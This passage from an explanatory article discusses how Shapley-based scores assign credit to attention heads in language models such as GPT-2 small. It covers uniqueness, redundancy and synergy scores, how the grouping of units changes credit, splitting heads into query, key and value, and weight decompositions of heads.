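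The paper's measurements do not rule out mechanisms that require several features at once, although it concludes that the model has none and that redundancy deepens with group size. Such a mechanism could also produce low percentages. If an output needs three features, removing any one of them causes the full damage, so the joint effect is 50 per cent of the sum of the individual effects for a pair and 33 per cent for all three. Features that back each other up perfectly would give more than 100 per cent.

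### Separate scores for uniqueness, redundancy and synergy

Aghilar and colleagues propose replacing the single signed score with three scores for each unit. If m is a unit's marginal contribution to a coalition T of the others, the scores are

$$U=\min_T m(T),\qquad R=m(\varnothing)-U,\qquad S=\max_T m(T)-m(\varnothing)$$

Uniqueness, U, is the least the unit adds to any coalition. Redundancy, R, is what it adds alone minus U, and synergy, S, is the most it adds to any coalition minus what it adds alone. The table gives these scores for the three-head example and the two pairs above.

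| Unit | Marginal contributions | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 6, 0, 10, 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Head C | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A backup | 6, 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A saboteur | 3, −3 | −3 | 6 | 0 |

The scores for head A are more informative than its Shapley value of 3.67 because they show that A has a substitute and supports another head. But backups and saboteurs have the same redundancy, and only uniqueness distinguishes them. The separate synergy and redundancy scores for pairs have no uniqueness component, so they cannot distinguish the two. A perfect backup's worst contribution is zero, so negative uniqueness is not a sign of one. This is another reason to doubt that the negative score of head 9.6 in GPT-2 small marks it as a backup.

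The scheme adapts an earlier method called Hi-Fi. Van Santen and colleagues show that with two sources, the redundancy and synergy from the information-theoretic version of Hi-Fi are the negative and positive parts of one signed score, so at least one of them is always zero. With more sources, both can be positive, but they usually come from comparisons with different partners. They therefore warn against adding the scores across sources. The same caution applies to heads, because each unit's three scores add up to its largest contribution. Those contributions are 10 for A, 10 for B and 4 for C, which total 24, although the network's score is only 10.

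Relying on extremes also makes the scores sensitive to noise. Suppose two heads never interact, but each of 256 measurements of their joint effect has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest measurement would be about 0.28 on average and the smallest about −0.28, so the pair would appear both synergistic and redundant. The plain average would typically be off by only about 0.006. In practice the errors are not independent, because every coalition uses the same prompts, but taking the maximum always favours measurements that happen to be too high.

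Finding the true extremes requires testing every coalition. For ten heads, Aghilar and colleagues tested 1,024 coalitions in about 21 minutes on one processor. At that rate, all 67 million coalitions of 26 heads would take about 2.6 years, so their larger analysis must have used a sample. If the other 16 heads stayed on in the ten-head game, the larger game includes every coalition from the smaller one, so head 9.6's worst contribution can only stay the same or fall. Yet its reported uniqueness rose from −1.214 to −1.061. The sample probably missed the worst coalition, although different prompts could also explain the change. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete sampling makes uniqueness look too high.

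Adding players can also change the scores greatly even without such errors. The synergy of head 9.9 rose from 0.586 with ten players to 2.560 with 26, and that of head 5.5 rose from 1.139 to 3.016. Each score is taken in the circumstances most favourable to the head within a particular game, and a larger game offers more circumstances. Searching for extremes one partner at a time would take less computation, but Van Santen and colleagues show that it misses parity entirely, because no single partner changes anything.

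The method has so far been better at finding synergy than redundancy. On artificial data with eight features and known interactions, Aghilar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between their pair synergy scores and the correct answers, but only 0.26 for pair redundancy. For single features, the correlations are 0.98 for uniqueness, 0.85 for synergy and 0.19 for redundancy. The redundancy scores, which are the ones most needed to interpret a negative index, are therefore the least reliable.

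### What counts as one unit?

All these scores also depend on how researchers divide the network. In the three-head example, suppose that A and B count as one unit. The merged unit scores 6 alone, C scores 0 alone and the two together score 10. C's Shapley value is then the average of 0 and 4, or 2.00, down from 2.67 when A and B were separate. The merged unit's value is 8, up from the combined 7.33 for A and B. These values change even though the network is the same and removing C still lowers its score from 10 to 6.

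The change comes from the dividend of −4 for all three heads. C receives a third of it in a game with three players and half in a game with two. Merging units does not change the shares of dividends for single units and pairs. Credit therefore depends on the grouping only when three or more units interact, and pair scores cannot isolate such interactions.

*The Shapley group value* (2014) defines a group's value by treating the group as a single player. *groupShapley* (2021) points out that this value generally differs from the sum of the members' separate values. Qu and colleagues treated each set of four heads as one unit, so they might have found a different credit for a set if they had analysed its heads singly and added up the results.

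The difference can be large. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study payments to people who supply training data. If two suppliers are both essential, each receives half of the payment. If one of them registers as two suppliers, each with an essential part of the data, that person's share rises to two thirds. In general, when one of n essential players splits into k essential parts, its total is multiplied by

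$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}$$

When one of two players splits into ten parts, its share can rise from 50 to 91 per cent. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls this tactic a "shell company attack". But splitting can also lower the total. In Shapley's glove market, two people who each own a right glove receive 33 cents between them, while one person who owned both would receive 50.

Researchers can increase the credit a part of a network gets by dividing it into more players. Suppose a task needs all 12 heads in a layer and also the layer's neurons. If each head is a separate player and the neurons form one player, the heads together get 12/13 of the credit, or 92 per cent. If the heads also form one player, they get half. A comparison between attention and neurons may therefore reflect the number of players more than how much each part contributes.

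### Parts of heads and groups of heads

An attention head is itself made of parts. Its query and key determine which tokens it reads from, and its value determines what it copies from them. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes where a head reads as easy to inspect, because researchers can plot the attention pattern, and what it copies as opaque.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) calculates Shapley values for the query, key and value within each head. Each of these three players is on when it uses activations from the normal prompt and off when it uses activations from a prompt with a different answer. The score is how closely the head's output aligns with a direction that separates the two answers. The calculation is exact because there are only three players.

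On the "Mary and John" task, the name movers in GPT-2 small got most of their credit from the query, and the S-inhibition heads got most of theirs from the key. These scores are more specific than a single value for each head, but they also depend on how the head is divided into players. Suppose a head scores 6 when its query, key and value all carry the right information, and 0 otherwise. If each is a player, each gets 2, so the query and key together get 4 for choosing where to read, and the value gets 2 for choosing what to copy. But the query and key could be counted as one player because they share a function, and then each function gets 3. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) also traces credit through the query, key and value, but divides it in proportion to each earlier component's contribution, so its results can differ from Shapley values.

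A whole head may also be the wrong unit to score. *Beyond Components* (2025) decomposed the weights of heads in GPT-2 small and found several independent functions in head 9.6, including one related to the importance of names and another to the start of a sequence. Ablating the head removes all of them at once. If one function helps performance and another hurts it, the head's Shapley value could be near zero even though both functions matter.

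Functions can also extend across heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple subcomponents, which in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. They trained the decomposition so that, on any input, only a few subcomponents would be necessary and the rest could be ablated in any combination with little effect, even when an adversary chose the combination. Their method looks for units that do not interact when they are not needed, whereas the usual approach takes heads as given and measures their interactions.

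So a Shapley value describes a head or neuron's role in a game whose other players the researcher has chosen, and is not a fixed property of the unit like its number of weights. Burnat and Davidson call their theorem "a boundary result, not a rejection of Shapley", since the value still divides credit consistently once the players are fixed. Likewise, an engineer can use values for single heads when pruning single heads, or values for groups of four when removing those groups. The values only need to predict which intervention will work, and the pruning results of Ghorbani and Zou and of Held and Yang show that they can.

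Steering offers some further support for using relative scores. Saurez and colleagues scored the heads of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters by how closely their outputs aligned with the direction for an emotion, then changed the activity of 25 selected heads. A separate classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8 per cent of the responses, compared with 53.1 per cent when the researchers asked for the emotion in the prompt. Accuracy on factual questions was almost the same, at 89.6 and 90.1 per cent. But steering did worse than prompting for anger, at 24.5 per cent compared with 55.1. The researchers also chose the number of heads by performance and did not report results for steering the same number of random heads. The head scores were direct alignments, not Shapley values, so the experiment supports using relative credit in general more than it supports the Shapley calculation.

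### From a joint effect to a computation

Scores can support useful predictions without explaining what the units compute. In GPT-2 small, the synergy between heads 4.11 and 5.5 shows that they achieve more together than separately in at least one coalition, but not what the earlier head writes or how the later one uses it. A complete table of coalition scores would not show this either. For example, the S-inhibition heads could direct the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the position where it occurs. If both methods worked equally well on the test sentences, all 1,024 coalition scores could be the same under either method.

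Van Santen and colleagues argue that statistical measures of synergy can't support a claim about mechanism without assumptions from outside the data. These include the causal order, the absence of hidden common causes and a scale on which "no interaction" is defined. Ablation helps with the causal questions because researchers change the network themselves, but they still have to choose the scale, and ablation doesn't show what information passes between units.

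*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) argues that the original study of the same circuit identified the heads but not what their computations mean, and it tries to supply that information. It decomposes the heads' weights and examines which components make a previous-token head attend from "went" to "John". Editing these components suppressed attention to the previous token at many positions. The paper also found one component that responds to "John" and another that responds to names.
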